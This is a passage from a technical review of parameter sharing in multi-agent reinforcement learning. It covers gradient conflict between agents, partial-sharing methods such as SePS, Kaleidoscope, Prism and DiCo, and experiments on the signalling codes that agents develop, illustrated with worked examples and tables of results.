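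The evidence about conflict itself is narrower. Tessera and colleagues report the cosine similarity between agents' gradients for the specialisation game. For Dispersion, they report the variance of the gradient, or how much it fluctuates between batches. HyperMARL lowered that variance, but lower variance does not necessarily mean less conflict between agents' gradients.

HyperMARL also needs careful tuning. On a 20-agent StarCraft-like map, agents with ordinary parameter sharing won 42% of battles at the highest of three learning rates. At that rate, the best of eight HyperMARL configurations won 45%, but the other seven won between 9% and 38%.

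### Neurons that stop learning and weights that disagree on scale

Conflict may also be concentrated in particular parts of a network. *GradPS* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies "futile neurons", whose updates cancel out because agents push them in conflicting directions. The paper links these neurons to slow learning and to agents that behave too much alike.

Qin and colleagues' remedy is to copy each futile neuron during training and assign each copy to a group of agents whose gradients conflict little. Suppose four agents push a neuron's weight by +0.8, +0.6, −0.7 and −0.6, which average to about 0.03. If the first two agents get one copy and the last two get another, the copies' weights move by +0.7 and −0.65. Each copy learns from only half of the team's experience, but the agents still share every neuron on which they agree. Qin and colleagues report that their method learned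 diverse policies and performed well.

*HPS* (2026), short for hyperspherical parameter sharing, splits the gradient for each neuron's vector of incoming weights into two parts. The tangential part turns the vector, which changes the inputs to which the neuron responds. The radial part changes the vector's length, which changes how strongly the neuron responds. Agents largely agreed on the direction but disagreed substantially on the scale, which suggests that even a neuron on which agents conflict contains something worth sharing.

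For example, suppose a neuron has weights (3, 4), and the gradients from two agents would both move this vector by 0.3 in the same direction at right angles to it, but one would also lengthen it by 0.5 and the other would shorten it by 0.5. The gradients are (0.06, 0.58) and (−0.54, −0.22). The cosine between them is about −0.47, so by the usual measure the agents are in conflict, although both gradients turn the vector the same way. Averaging them keeps the whole turn and cancels only the change in length.

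The remedy is to fix the length of every shared weight vector at 1, so that training can change only its direction. A small additional component produces multipliers for each agent that strengthen or weaken the neuron's response. This method beat the best existing ones on two versions of the StarCraft benchmark, a set of simulated robot tasks and a predator-prey game. Its inventors argue that splitting a network into agent-specific parts discards directional updates that agents could have shared. The same objection applies to copying a neuron, since two groups of agents that differ only in the scale they need would each have to learn the direction from fewer samples.

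These remedies differ mainly in what the agent index can change. In an ordinary shared network, the index adds a constant to each neuron in the first layer. In HPS it multiplies the response of neurons, and in HyperMARL it determines all the weights. Agents can differ more when the index controls more, but this usually means training more weights.

### Shared networks that fail because agents keep changing

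A shared network can fail even when every agent has the same task. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbors. Two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can gain in a single round by defecting. In the version they used, full cooperation is stable and gives the highest reward. All agents shared one Q-network with no agent index as input.

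Agents cooperated less after training with more exploration. The decline was smooth, appeared in averages over 30 runs and persisted in grids of up to 2,500 agents. Training appeared stable because the Q-values stayed bounded, but the gap between the values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero, so the network barely distinguished the two actions.

Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to a shared representation that cannot accommodate incompatible signals from different agents. Their experiments make a simple lack of capacity an unlikely cause. Each agent sees only five binary numbers, its own last action and those of its four neighbors, so the network receives 32 different inputs. Its 96 hidden units are more than enough to give each input its own pair of values. Wider networks cooperated more when exploration was low but still collapsed when it was high.

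Missing information is a better explanation. If four neighbors cooperated in the last round, that might mean stable cooperation early in training but a random fluctuation among defectors later on. The network has to assign the same value to both situations. When Weng and Lee added the current level of exploration and the stage of training to the input, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. Adding only one gave weaker and less reliable gains. Both signals are identical for all agents, so they cannot have helped by telling agents apart.

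The role of sharing in this collapse is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. Weng and Lee write there that the problem disappears without parameter sharing, but they didn't test agents with fully separate networks. The closest comparison divides the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. At high exploration, the groups regained some of their tolerance for harsher payoffs, while the fully shared network kept losing it. However, the groups cooperated so little overall that Weng and Lee had to define their collapse by a cooperation level of 15%, compared with 55% for the shared network.

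Weng and Lee's test without exploration, which they describe as greedy, also leaves some doubt because it seems to have been more random than their main tests. The agents choose by a softmax rule, in which a lower temperature makes the action with the higher value more likely. The main tests used a temperature of 0.10, and the greedy test used 1. If two actions' Q-values differ by 0.1, agents choose the better action 73% of the time at the lower temperature and only 52% at the higher one. This comparison assumes that the paper uses the same temperature scale for both.

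*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Azusa Yamaguchi, describes a different effect of changing partners. Its agents move on a grid towards a single goal, and an episode succeeds if all of them reach it. Yamaguchi varied the size of the grid and the proportion of squares occupied by agents. Teams whose agents had an index coordinated well on small, sparse grids, fluctuated at intermediate settings and jammed on large or crowded ones.

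Without the index, the success rate was flat across densities and none of these distinct regimes appeared. Gradients also became much larger, often several times their size with an index. Yamaguchi attributes this to identical policies producing similar updates, which reinforce one another instead of cancelling. This could happen, since four gradients of length 1 add up to a length of 4 if they point the same way, but only 2 if they are at right angles to one another. However, gradients also grow when a network makes larger errors, and the paper does not measure the angles between agents' gradients.

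The paper measures arrival times, success and instability, but not whether agents take on different roles. Its results therefore show that an index changes how a team learns, but not that it leads to a division of labour. The explanation for the missing regimes is also incomplete. Yamaguchi argues that the index creates differences between agents, which make each agent's environment drift during training. Removing the index removes one source of difference, but each agent's partners still change their policy as the shared network learns, so its environment still drifts.

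### Does conflict cause the lost performance?

Conflict between agents' gradients can be a result of a poor policy as well as its cause. Suppose a shared network settles on a compromise that suits neither of two agents. Training stops there because the agents' gradients sum to zero, so if either gradient is nonzero, the two must be exactly opposite. A cosine similarity of −1 between the gradients at the end of training therefore shows that the network has reached a compromise, but not why it did.

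Performance can also suffer when the agents' gradients do not conflict. In the XOR game, which rewards two agents for choosing different actions, suppose a shared policy without an agent index chooses A with probability 0.6. Each agent would do better by choosing A less often, so both agents' gradients lower the shared probability. Their expected gradients are identical until the probability reaches one half, where both are zero. The team is then stuck at half the possible reward, and adjusting the gradients would not help.

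One of the easier rival explanations to test is that a shared network is too small to store several behaviors. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a task where each agent had to reach the landmark of its own color, which it could not see and had to infer from its index. The researchers widened the shared network as they added colors, and concluded that the bottleneck was interference between agents learning on the same weights. The HyperMARL tests with larger networks also suggest that size is not the bottleneck. Ruling out size still leaves noisy gradients, agents that start out too similar, and missing information as possible causes.

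A more direct test would change the gradients but keep the network, the data and the starting weights the same. Gradient projection, a method from multi-task learning, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the example with two weights, it changes the gradients from (0.8, 0.3) and (−0.7, 0.4) to about (0.33, 0.57) and (−0.22, 0.58), which no longer conflict. If a shared network trained this way scored as well as separate networks, conflict would be a likely cause of its earlier, lower scores. Conflict would probably have been a symptom if the scores stayed low after it disappeared.

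Existing studies only come close to this test. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) adjusts gradients to resolve conflicts between an agent's own reward and the team's, not between agents that share weights. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed how much each role in a language-model team contributed to the shared gradient. In a single run, the shared model then learned almost as fast as separate ones. This result supports the idea that shared gradients can slow learning, but the problem was that one role contributed too much to the gradient, not that the roles opposed one another.

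Researchers could also take one task and gradually increase the proportion of situations in which two agents need opposite actions, then check whether scores fall as conflict increases. They could measure conflict early in training, before scores diverge, and see whether it predicts which runs will end with low scores. For GradPS, a useful control would copy the same number of randomly chosen neurons. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from the extra weights or the looser sharing rather than from finding the neurons where updates cancel.

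Even a successful projection would not resolve a conflict over a single weight. In the example above, it raises the average push on the second weight, which both agents push up, from 0.35 to 0.58, but the average push on the first weight, which they push in opposite directions, stays at about 0.05. If the agents really need different values for that weight, they must stop sharing it or adjust its effect in some other way.

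## Trials of methods that share only part of the network

Since 2021, researchers have tried several ways to share only part of what agents learn. The methods let agents differ in whole networks, neurons, single weights or the final step that produces an action. The trials also compare teams that share everything, nothing or something in between, which shows how much sharing suits a task.

### One network for each group of agents

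*Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* introduced a method (SePS) that sorts agents into groups before training and gives each group its own network. It finds the groups in four steps:

1. All agents act at random for a while. The algorithm stores each agent's observations, actions and rewards.
2. An encoder network takes only an agent's number and outputs an embedding of five numbers. A decoder network takes this embedding with the agent's current observation and action, and predicts its reward and next observation.
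3. Training improves the predictions. The decoder already has the observation and action, so the embedding can help only by describing how this agent's rewards and observations differ from those of other agents.
4. A clustering algorithm groups agents with similar embeddings. A standard score of how well the clusters separate can set their number.

Suppose agent 1 earns reward near red landmarks and agent 2 near blue ones, but neither can see its own color. The decoder cannot predict both rewards from the same embedding, so training pushes the two embeddings apart.

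The clusters matched the agents' true types in every environment and every run. In a warehouse test with nine robots and three colors, having too many clusters did little harm, but having too few lowered returns.

The table shows each arrangement's highest average return in tasks with several types of agents. Returns in the landmark tasks are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Separate | Shared, no index | Shared with index | One network per group |
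|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 15 agents, 3 colors | −190 | −612 | −221 | −180 |
| Landmarks, 30 agents, 5 colors, different sensors | −398 | −1,423 | −948 | −374 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots, 2 types | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots, 2 types | 0.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
| Foraging, 12 agents, 3 levels | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| StarCraft MMM2, 3 unit types | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

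The landmark tasks are the clearest evidence that sharing one network among all agents can hurt performance. A shared network without an index must fail there because the agents cannot see their own color. With three colors, adding an index nearly closed the gap. With five colors and different sensors, the network with an index did about two and a half times as badly as one network per group.

The warehouse results support sharing among identical agents. Sixteen separate networks learned almost nothing, but two networks, each shared by eight robots with the same job, reached a return of 32.3. The shared network with an agent index also did well on average, but its returns varied widely between runs (standard deviation 15).

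Grouping also saves computation. With 30 agents, a training step took little more than half as long as with separate networks. With 200 agents, separate networks required too much computation for Christianos and colleagues to train.

Identical agents have the same rewards and dynamics, so the method should put them all in one cluster, which is plain parameter sharing without an agent index. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge that identical agents may still need different roles. They suggest clustering again with data from trained policies, but they did not test this.

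### Fixed subnetworks inside one network

If each group of agents has its own network, each network trains only on its group's samples, and memory use grows with the number of groups. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Sung, 2023) instead uses one network and switches off different neurons for each agent. Before training, its method (SNP-PS) removes a fixed share of neurons at random from each agent's copy of a layer, and these choices stay the same throughout training.

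If the method removes 10% of a layer's neurons for each agent, any two agents still share about 81% of the layer. On average, 90% of the team uses each neuron and contributes to its training.

Kim and Sung tested pruning on three StarCraft maps where every friendly unit is a marine, a map with a mixed team, and two foraging tasks with agents of different levels. The baselines were full sharing, full sharing with an agent index, and SePS. The index helped the teams of five and eight marines, but it did not help the team of 27 marines or the mixed team, and it slowed their training. Pruning did better than every baseline, with a particularly large gain when five marines fought six.

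The gain disappeared in a control where all agents shared the same pruned network, so it came from differences between the agents and not from pruning itself. In a second control, removing random weights instead of whole neurons did worse than plain sharing.

The comparison still gives pruning one advantage. Kim and Sung adjusted how much to prune on different maps, pruning both hidden layers for the five marines but only one for the others, while full sharing has no such setting to adjust.

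*Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdaPS, which combines clustering with subnetworks. AdaPS groups agents as SePS does, then feeds each group's average embedding into a small random network that is never trained. This network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every neuron in the shared policy, and the group uses only the neurons that score above 0.2. Groups with similar embeddings should therefore get similar subnetworks, whereas SNP-PS assigns subnetworks without regard to how similar agents are.

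In a landmark task with 30 agents of three colors, separate networks needed 30 times as many parameters as AdaPS, and SePS needed three times as many. AdaPS did about as well as separate networks in that task and did best in foraging. In the warehouse, separate networks performed about as well as every other method except full sharing without an index. But they failed almost completely in the larger warehouses of Christianos and colleagues, so the value of sharing in this task depends on the set-up.

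### Masks that change during training

Random subnetworks may give agents different weights where sharing would work better, and shared weights where they need to differ. *Kaleidoscope* (Li, Pan and Zhang, 2024) instead learns which weights each agent uses during training. Each agent has its own threshold for every shared weight, and uses the weight only if the weight's absolute value exceeds that threshold. If a weight is 0.3, an agent with a threshold of 0.2 uses it, while an agent with a threshold of 0.4 treats it as 0.

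The method needs two additions to work. The first is a diversity bonus that rewards pairs of agents for using different weights, with large weights counting more. The second resets some of the weights that no agent uses, so that the number of weights in use does not gradually shrink.

The bonus mattered most. Without it, the masks lowered performance because they shrank each agent's network without making the agents usefully different, so Kaleidoscope does not find the right amount of sharing from the task reward alone. Masks fixed from the start also did worse than learned ones. Li, Pan and Zhang set the bonus strength to 0.1 for robot tasks, 0.5 for particle tasks and 5 for StarCraft, and found that too much or too little hurt performance.

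Li, Pan and Zhang tested Kaleidoscope in eleven scenarios, two of which have homogeneous agents. In one of these, four predators chase two prey. Predators that shared all their parameters pursued the same prey and ignored the other, whereas predators with learned masks split into two teams and surrounded both. They report that Kaleidoscope outperformed both full sharing and separate networks overall.

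Kim and colleagues found that separate networks beat a fully shared one in multi-agent MuJoCo. In the Kaleidoscope tests, however, a shared network with an agent index generally beat separate networks on these tasks, except on a four-agent ant. Much of the apparent harm from sharing in these tasks therefore seems to come from leaving out the index.

### Shared directions with individual strengths

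Prism, which Kim and colleagues published in February 2026, gives each agent far fewer parameters of its own. It uses singular value decomposition to write a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a strength called a singular value. All agents share the patterns, but each agent can weaken some of them.

Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and these weights:

W = [3 1; 1 3] = 4 × [½ ½; ½ ½] + 2 × [½ −½; −½ ½]

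Semicolons separate the rows. The first pattern responds when the inputs agree, and its strength is 4. The second responds when they differ, and its strength is 2. Suppose all agents use the first pattern at full strength, agent 1 multiplies the second by 0.9, and agent 2 multiplies it by 0.1. Their weights become:

- Agent 1: [2.9 1.1; 1.1 2.9]
- Agent 2: [2.1 1.9; 1.9 2.1]

For the input (1, 1), both agents output (4, 4). For the input (1, −1), agent 1 outputs (1.8, −1.8) and agent 2 outputs (0.2, −0.2). All four weights differ between the agents, but the differences come from a single number per agent.

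In Prism, each agent learns thresholds that determine these multipliers. The multipliers always lie between 0 and 1, so an agent can weaken a pattern but cannot reverse it within one layer. HPS, described in the previous section, similarly shares directions and lets agents differ in scale. Prism also uses a diversity bonus like Kaleidoscope's, and a penalty that keeps the patterns from overlapping.

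Kim and colleagues compared Prism with separate networks, full sharing with and without an index, and all the partial methods described so far, running each five times. In level-based foraging and SMACv2, Prism matched or outperformed the other methods. SePS did poorly there, which they attribute to its reliance on data from before training. In MuJoCo, Prism was consistently competitive with the other methods, including Kaleidoscope, and often better.

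Their ablations suggest that the best amount of sharing depends on the task. On a SMACv2 map, agents learned faster when they had to share more of the patterns. On the MuJoCo ant, the shared proportion hardly mattered, but doubling the diversity bonus improved the final result and removing the bonus substantially hurt performance.

Part of Prism's advantage on the ant comes from storing weights as patterns and strengths, not from giving agents different weights. Kim and colleagues found that this change alone improved a fully shared network with an index. Adding individual masks and the diversity bonus improved it further.

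### Fixing how far the policies differ

Diversity bonuses change the agents' objective and do not guarantee a particular level of diversity. *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) introduced DiCo (diversity control), which sets the difference between policies to a chosen value without changing the reward.

System neural diversity (SND) measures how differently agents would act on the same observation. For agents that output one definite action, the difference between two agents is the distance between their actions. For agents that output a bell curve over actions, it is the Wasserstein distance between the curves. With a single action dimension, this is the square root of the sum of the squared difference in means and the squared difference in standard deviations. For example, the distance between a curve with mean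 0 and standard deviation 1 and a curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 5 is √(9 + 16) = 5. SND averages the distances over all pairs of agents and a large set of observations.

DiCo computes each agent's action by adding the output of a network that all agents share to the output of the agent's own network. It multiplies all the individual networks' outputs by the target diversity divided by their current diversity.

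Suppose three agents see the same observation and choose how hard to push. The shared part outputs 1 and the individual parts output −1, 0 and 2, so the agents push with forces of 0, 1 and 3. The distances between these forces are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the SND is 2. If the target SND is 1, DiCo halves the individual parts. The forces become 0.5, 1 and 2, and the SND becomes 1.

A target SND of 0 leaves only the shared network, which receives no agent index. The agents can still divide up work if they see different things, because SND compares agents only on identical observations.

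The tasks that Bettini and colleagues chose range from ones where agents must spread out to ones where they should act alike:

| Task | What the agents do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | Four agents collect four pieces of food | Highest diversity learned the best plan fastest |
| Sampling | Three agents explore an area | Highest diversity covered the area best |
| Tag | Two agents chase a third | Doubling the diversity that unconstrained agents reached almost doubled the reward |
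| Navigation, same goal | Two agents go to one place | Zero diversity was best |
| Reverse Transport | Four agents push a package from inside | Little or no diversity learned fastest |

In Dispersion, all four agents start at the same point and see the same thing, so a shared network without an agent index fails for the same reason as in the XOR game. The test shows that diversity is necessary, but not that DiCo is better than adding an index.

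Tag is more informative, because the agents start in different places. Both the fully shared agents and the unconstrained ones, which had individual networks but no target, only chased the evader. With a higher target, one agent could cut off the evader's escape while the other chased it.

The right diversity target varies by task, and a bad one can ruin training. In a version of navigation with different goals, more diversity helped up to a point, but a target of 1.5 made learning unstable because agents could no longer act alike where they needed to. Bettini and colleagues suggest training at several targets, or setting only a minimum or maximum. DiCo requires continuous actions, such as forces, so it does not apply directly to StarCraft or grid tasks.

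### Soccer with identical players

*The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) tested DiCo, which controls diversity, on teams of physically identical players learning soccer against hand-written opponents. In the five-a-side version without kicking, DiCo teams reached an average score of about 1, which means they scored in nearly every match. Teams that shared all their parameters averaged 0.75. When diversity was unconstrained, the players' behavior diverged too much for them to share common skills.

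One player in the diverse team became a goalkeeper, while players with shared parameters often all chased the ball. In two-a-side matches, the diverse players also learned to pass.

The averages come from only three training runs. The best shared team also scored about 1, so the lower average suggests that other runs did worse, not that a shared policy cannot solve the task. Bettini and colleagues then played the best diverse team against the best shared team 10,000 times. The diverse team won 50.6% of matches and drew or lost the rest.

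The soccer teams that shared everything had no index. Bettini and colleagues tested one in Pac-Men, where four identical agents start at a crossroads and find food at the ends of four corridors. The index let a shared network send agents down different corridors, but over six runs that network learned more slowly and reached a lower reward than teams with a high minimum diversity. This is direct evidence that an index may not be enough for identical agents in a task designed to reward spreading out.

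### Memory and settings

The table counts the parameters each method trains for one layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs in a team of ten agents. It leaves out biases and assumes DiCo's individual networks are as large as its shared one.

| Method | Numbers to train | Main choice before training |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 4,096 | None |
| Separate networks | 40,960 | None |
| SePS, three groups | 12,288 | Number of groups |
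| SNP-PS | 4,096 | Share of neurons to remove |
| AdaPS | 4,096 | Number of groups and cut-off for neurons |
| Kaleidoscope | 45,056 | Strength of the diversity bonus |
| Prism | 8,896 | Diversity bonus and proportion of shared patterns |
| DiCo | 45,056 | Target diversity |

An index adds 640 weights to a full-sharing network, all in its first layer. SNP-PS and AdaPS also store fixed on-off switches for neurons, which take little space.

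Kaleidoscope trains more parameters than separate networks do, because each agent has its own threshold for every weight. Its advantages are that all agents' experience improves the same weights and that the trained policies need less computation. In MuJoCo, they needed 68% as much as a shared network with an agent index. DiCo takes more computation to run, because each action requires both the shared network and an individual one.

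Prism starts with about twice as many numbers as full sharing because it stores the patterns as two matrices, but it adds only 64 per agent. In a team of 1,024 agents, Kim and colleagues found that these per-agent additions made up 99.9% of total storage for Kaleidoscope, 32% for SNP-PS and 15% for Prism.

None of the methods requires researchers to list the groups in advance, but they often do. For SMACv2, both the Kaleidoscope and Prism experiments assigned masks by unit type, so two units of the same type always shared the whole network.

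### Gains over an index when agents are identical

The gains are best documented for mixed teams. Using one network per group beat using a single shared network given each agent's index by 11 points of return in the larger warehouse and by 0.06 in foraging. On the mixed StarCraft map the two scored 179 and 168, a difference within the variation between runs.

For identical agents, some methods that share only part of the network beat full sharing with an agent index. The evidence comes from Kim and Sung's three marine maps, Kaleidoscope's particle tasks and the Pac-Men test. The papers report these comparisons as learning curves and give no margins in their text.

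Partial sharing has little room to improve results on many marine maps, because a shared network with an index already won about nine in ten battles or more on them in the MAPPO comparisons described earlier. Kim and Sung used QMIX, a different algorithm, so some of their improvement may be due to a weaker baseline.

Kim and colleagues call SMACv2 homogeneous because its best strategies are largely uniform, while Li, Pan and Zhang call it heterogeneous because its units have different types. Prism's results on SMACv2 therefore do not show whether individual masks would help a team made up of one type.

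The benefit of partial sharing depends on whether identical agents have to split up. It helped in the predator task and Pac-Men, where agents that all follow the same route leave prey or food behind. When two agents headed for the same goal or four agents pushed one package, the best or fastest learners had little or no diversity, and a fully shared network was enough.

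## Signalling experiments on the languages that agents develop

Signalling usually requires identical agents to behave alike. In the 2016 experiments by Foerster and colleagues, teams that shared a network sometimes learned to signal when teams with separate networks failed. Later experiments examine the codes that agents develop and which agents can understand them.

### One fact, one signal, two codes

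Suppose an agent can see whether a door is locked and can send its teammates a 0 or a 1. It could use 1 for "locked" and 0 for "open", or the reverse. Both codes work equally well, but the agents have to use the same one.

If n agents each choose between two codes by tossing a coin, each of the other n − 1 agents matches the first with probability 1/2, so they all agree with probability 2^(1−n). This is 0.5 for two agents, 0.125 for four and about 0.002 for ten. Copies of one network without an agent index always agree, because they share the same mapping from inputs to signals.

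As the number of facts to report grows, separate agents quickly become very unlikely to start with the same code by chance. Three facts and three signals allow 3! = 6 one-to-one codes, and ten of each allow 3,628,800. Separate agents can still adapt to one another if they train together, but parameter sharing removes the need for this adaptation.

Agents that share a network can again develop separate codes if the network receives an agent index. For example, it can learn to send 1 for "locked" when it acts for agent 1 and 0 when it acts for agent 2. One hidden layer is enough, because this is the same reversal as in the earlier example, where one agent copies a bit and the other inverts it.

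Sharing weights across agents also does not ensure that a network sends and reads messages in the same code. In RIAL, for example, messages enter the network through one set of weights and leave through another, so an untrained shared network might send in code A and read in code B. Training removes the mismatch, because every message that one copy receives comes from another copy, and a team that misreads its own code gets less reward. If the sending and reading halves of a network each start with one of two codes at random, all eight halves of four separate networks match before training with probability 1/128, compared with 1/2 for the two halves of a shared network.

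### Pairs with private codes

Two agents with separate networks can communicate perfectly without sharing a code. If agent 1 sends messages in code A and agent 2 sends them in code B, each only has to learn to read the other's code. The team's reward therefore cannot be used to tell whether they share a code. Pairing an agent with a copy of itself is a better test, because an agent that sends in one code and reads another will misunderstand its copy.

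Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, tested whether agents could communicate with copies of themselves. Two agents each saw half of an image and had to choose, from a list of ten, the caption that described the whole image, before and after exchanging messages. Each agent had its own network, and both sent and received messages. The pair learned to succeed at a high rate, but when either agent played with its own copy, success fell to 10%, the rate expected from guessing. In groups of three, four, five, eight and ten, agents did as well with their copies as with their partners.

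The locked door shows why a third agent can make this difference. Agent 3 hears from agents 1 and 2. If it cannot tell who is speaking and there are no spare signals, it can give each signal only one meaning, so agents 1 and 2 must use the same code. The same reasoning applies to the other two listeners, so all three agents must use one code for both sending and interpreting signals. The argument fails if there are spare signals, because agent 1 could use signals 0 and 1 while agent 2 used 2 and 3.

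*From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among agents that move around. On a 5 × 5 grid with two items, each agent knows the score of only one item, and both agents must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same time. Each can send one of four signals at each step. The agents share no weights. The table gives success rates and a measure of how often two agents send the same signals in the same situation.

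| Training | Success with partners | Success with own copy | Message similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, always with each other | 0.987 | 0.065 | 0.215 |
| Two agents, sometimes with their own copies | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.598 |
| Three agents, never with their own copies | 0.977 | 0.944 | 0.527 |

Letting agents sometimes play with their own copies is close to occasional parameter sharing. In those episodes, one network without an index acts for both players and learns from the result. This was enough to replace the private codes with ones that each agent could itself read, but it lowered success with the partner by about two points. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues did not include a team that always shared its weights, but they suggest that harder tasks may require agents to share parameters or gradients to keep training stable.

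In another experiment, 15 agents formed a ring and each trained only with its two neighbors. When agents also practiced some of the time with copies of themselves, communication success fell gradually as the distance between two agents grew, so agents that had never met could still communicate somewhat. Without that practice, agents learned to read their neighbors' codes but did not use those codes in their own messages.

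### Tying the two halves of one agent together

An agent can share weights between its own speaking and listening while sharing none with other agents, as in *NeLLCom-X* (Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza, 2024). Each agent has one network for speaking and one for listening, and both use the same embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word and each meaning. When training changes how an agent represents a word as a listener, it also changes how the agent represents that word as a speaker.

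In experiments by Lian and colleagues, agents first learn a small artificial language, with 19 words for describing who did what to whom, and then talk to one another to earn a reward for being understood. Lian and colleagues found that tying the embeddings of an agent's two networks was not enough for the agent to keep understanding itself, because the remaining layers could still drift apart. Agents also had to practice on their own messages, and in most experiments an agent took one turn with itself after every ten turns with others. Agents that started with different languages quickly moved towards one that both could understand. But a pair that begins with a working language faces an easier problem than agents that begin with random symbols, as in the 2016 experiments.

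Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, built agents that use all their weights for both speaking and listening. Each agent has one encoder for objects and one for symbols, and agents do not share weights with one another. They meet in random pairs. The speaker sends one of 100 symbols, choosing one that fits the target object better than the other objects in view, and the listener points to the object that best fits the symbol.

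They compared this population with one in which five agents only spoke and five only listened. The table shows percentages averaged over ten runs of two million interactions. "Same symbol" is the probability that two agents would use the same symbol for the same target.

| Scenes | Success, both roles | Same symbol, both roles | Success, fixed roles | Same symbol, fixed roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
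| Three colors | 99.1 | 93.2 | 97.4 | 5.8 |
| Two objects in a photograph | 99.6 | 94.1 | 97.9 | 1.6 |
| Ten faces | 97.4 | 82.7 | 88.5 | 13.8 |
| Ten everyday photographs | 96.5 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 10.1 |

On the photographs with two objects, the population with fixed roles succeeded 98% of the time, although its speakers almost never used the same symbol. About 20 symbols made up nearly all of its messages, compared with about four in the population where every agent both spoke and listened. Five speakers with private vocabularies of four symbols each would need 20 symbols, so the listeners had probably learned a separate vocabulary for each speaker.

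Agreement on the photographs with two objects was 91% to 92% in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, each trained for the same number of interactions. Success fell only from 99% to 96% as the population grew. Newcomers also learned more uniform languages faster, needing fewer than 5,000 interactions on average, compared with 10,000 for the least uniform languages.

This shows that a thousand separate networks can arrive at a common code, but it does not contradict the 2016 failures of separate networks. RIAL agents learned only from the team's reward, whereas Toquebiau and colleagues told a listener the right answer when it guessed wrong. They also trained listeners to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. Without imitation, agreement was still 54% to 76%, so the other features of the design account for much of it.

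Two of those features changed together, because the agents that took both roles also used the same weights for both. An experiment with agents that switch roles but use separate weights for speaking and listening would separate the two features. Graesser and colleagues came close to testing this, since their agents reached a common code in groups of three or more without a mechanism designed to tie speaking to listening.

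### Populations in which agents only speak or only listen

Many researchers expected larger groups of agents to develop better languages, because larger groups of people do so in laboratory experiments. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, tested this with equal numbers of speakers and listeners, each with its own network. A speaker described an object with four attributes, and a listener had to reconstruct the object from that description. Neither agreement among speakers nor the structure of the language improved as the population grew, and none of the four reported correlations between population size and language quality was positive.

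Rita and colleagues call these populations homogeneous, meaning that all agents learn at the same speed and under the same settings. They then varied the speeds in a population of two speakers and two listeners. The speakers agreed closely when they learned much faster than the listeners, and the language was worse when the listeners learned faster. A slow listener hardly changes while the speakers learn, so both speakers face the same fixed problem and tend to settle on the same code. A fast listener soon learns whatever code a speaker uses, so the speaker has little reason to change it.

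When Rita and colleagues gave agents random learning speeds, larger populations developed more uniform languages, with agreement rising from a low level to almost the maximum as the number of speakers grew from 2 to 20. But no mixed population beat the best result from two speakers and two listeners with well-chosen speeds. Agents can therefore reach agreement through the timing of their updates, without sharing weights.

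Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* why adding agents need not lead to a common language. Two senders might describe cats and dogs with four available signals. Sender 1 uses 0 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and sender 2 uses 2 and 3 respectively. A receiver that hears from both can learn all four meanings and never make a mistake, so nothing pushes the senders to use the same signals.

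The general argument starts from the best possible receiver. When it hears message m, the probability it gives to object x is proportional to

p(x) × [π₁(m | x) + π₂(m | x) + … + π_N(m | x)],

where p(x) is how often x occurs and πᵢ(m | x) is the probability that sender i uses m for x. The receiver depends only on the sum over senders, as if it were listening to one sender that mixes all their habits. The population then maximizes the reward of that mixture, and the formula for this goal is the same for two senders or two hundred.

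Michel and colleagues made one change to this setup, pairing each receiver with a sender to form an agent and training the receiver only on that sender's messages. Senders still earned rewards when other agents' receivers understood them. In the example, receiver 1 has now learned only signals 0 and 1, so sender 2 gets little reward from it for sending a 2 and is pushed towards using 0 for "cat" as well. Every sender and receiver still had its own weights.

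They arranged 20 such agents in a ring, trained each with its neighbors and then tested agents that had never met. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Data and training | Training partners | New partners |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, standard | 97.1 | 5.4 |
| Photographs, receiver learns from its own sender | 99.8 | 96.2 |
| Abstract objects, standard | 99.9 | 7.8 |
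| Abstract objects, receiver learns from its own sender | 99.8 | 40.4 |

The 40% is an average, and results varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 29 points, so some distant pairs understood each other and others hardly did. Still, restricting what receivers learn from turned a chain of local languages into something close to one language for the photographs.

A shared network without an index has a similar property without any special training rule. It has only one speaking half, so its listening half trains on messages from that half. The mixture in the formula above also reduces to a single sender, so listeners never have to learn several codes at once.

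### Sharing weights remains untested in these studies

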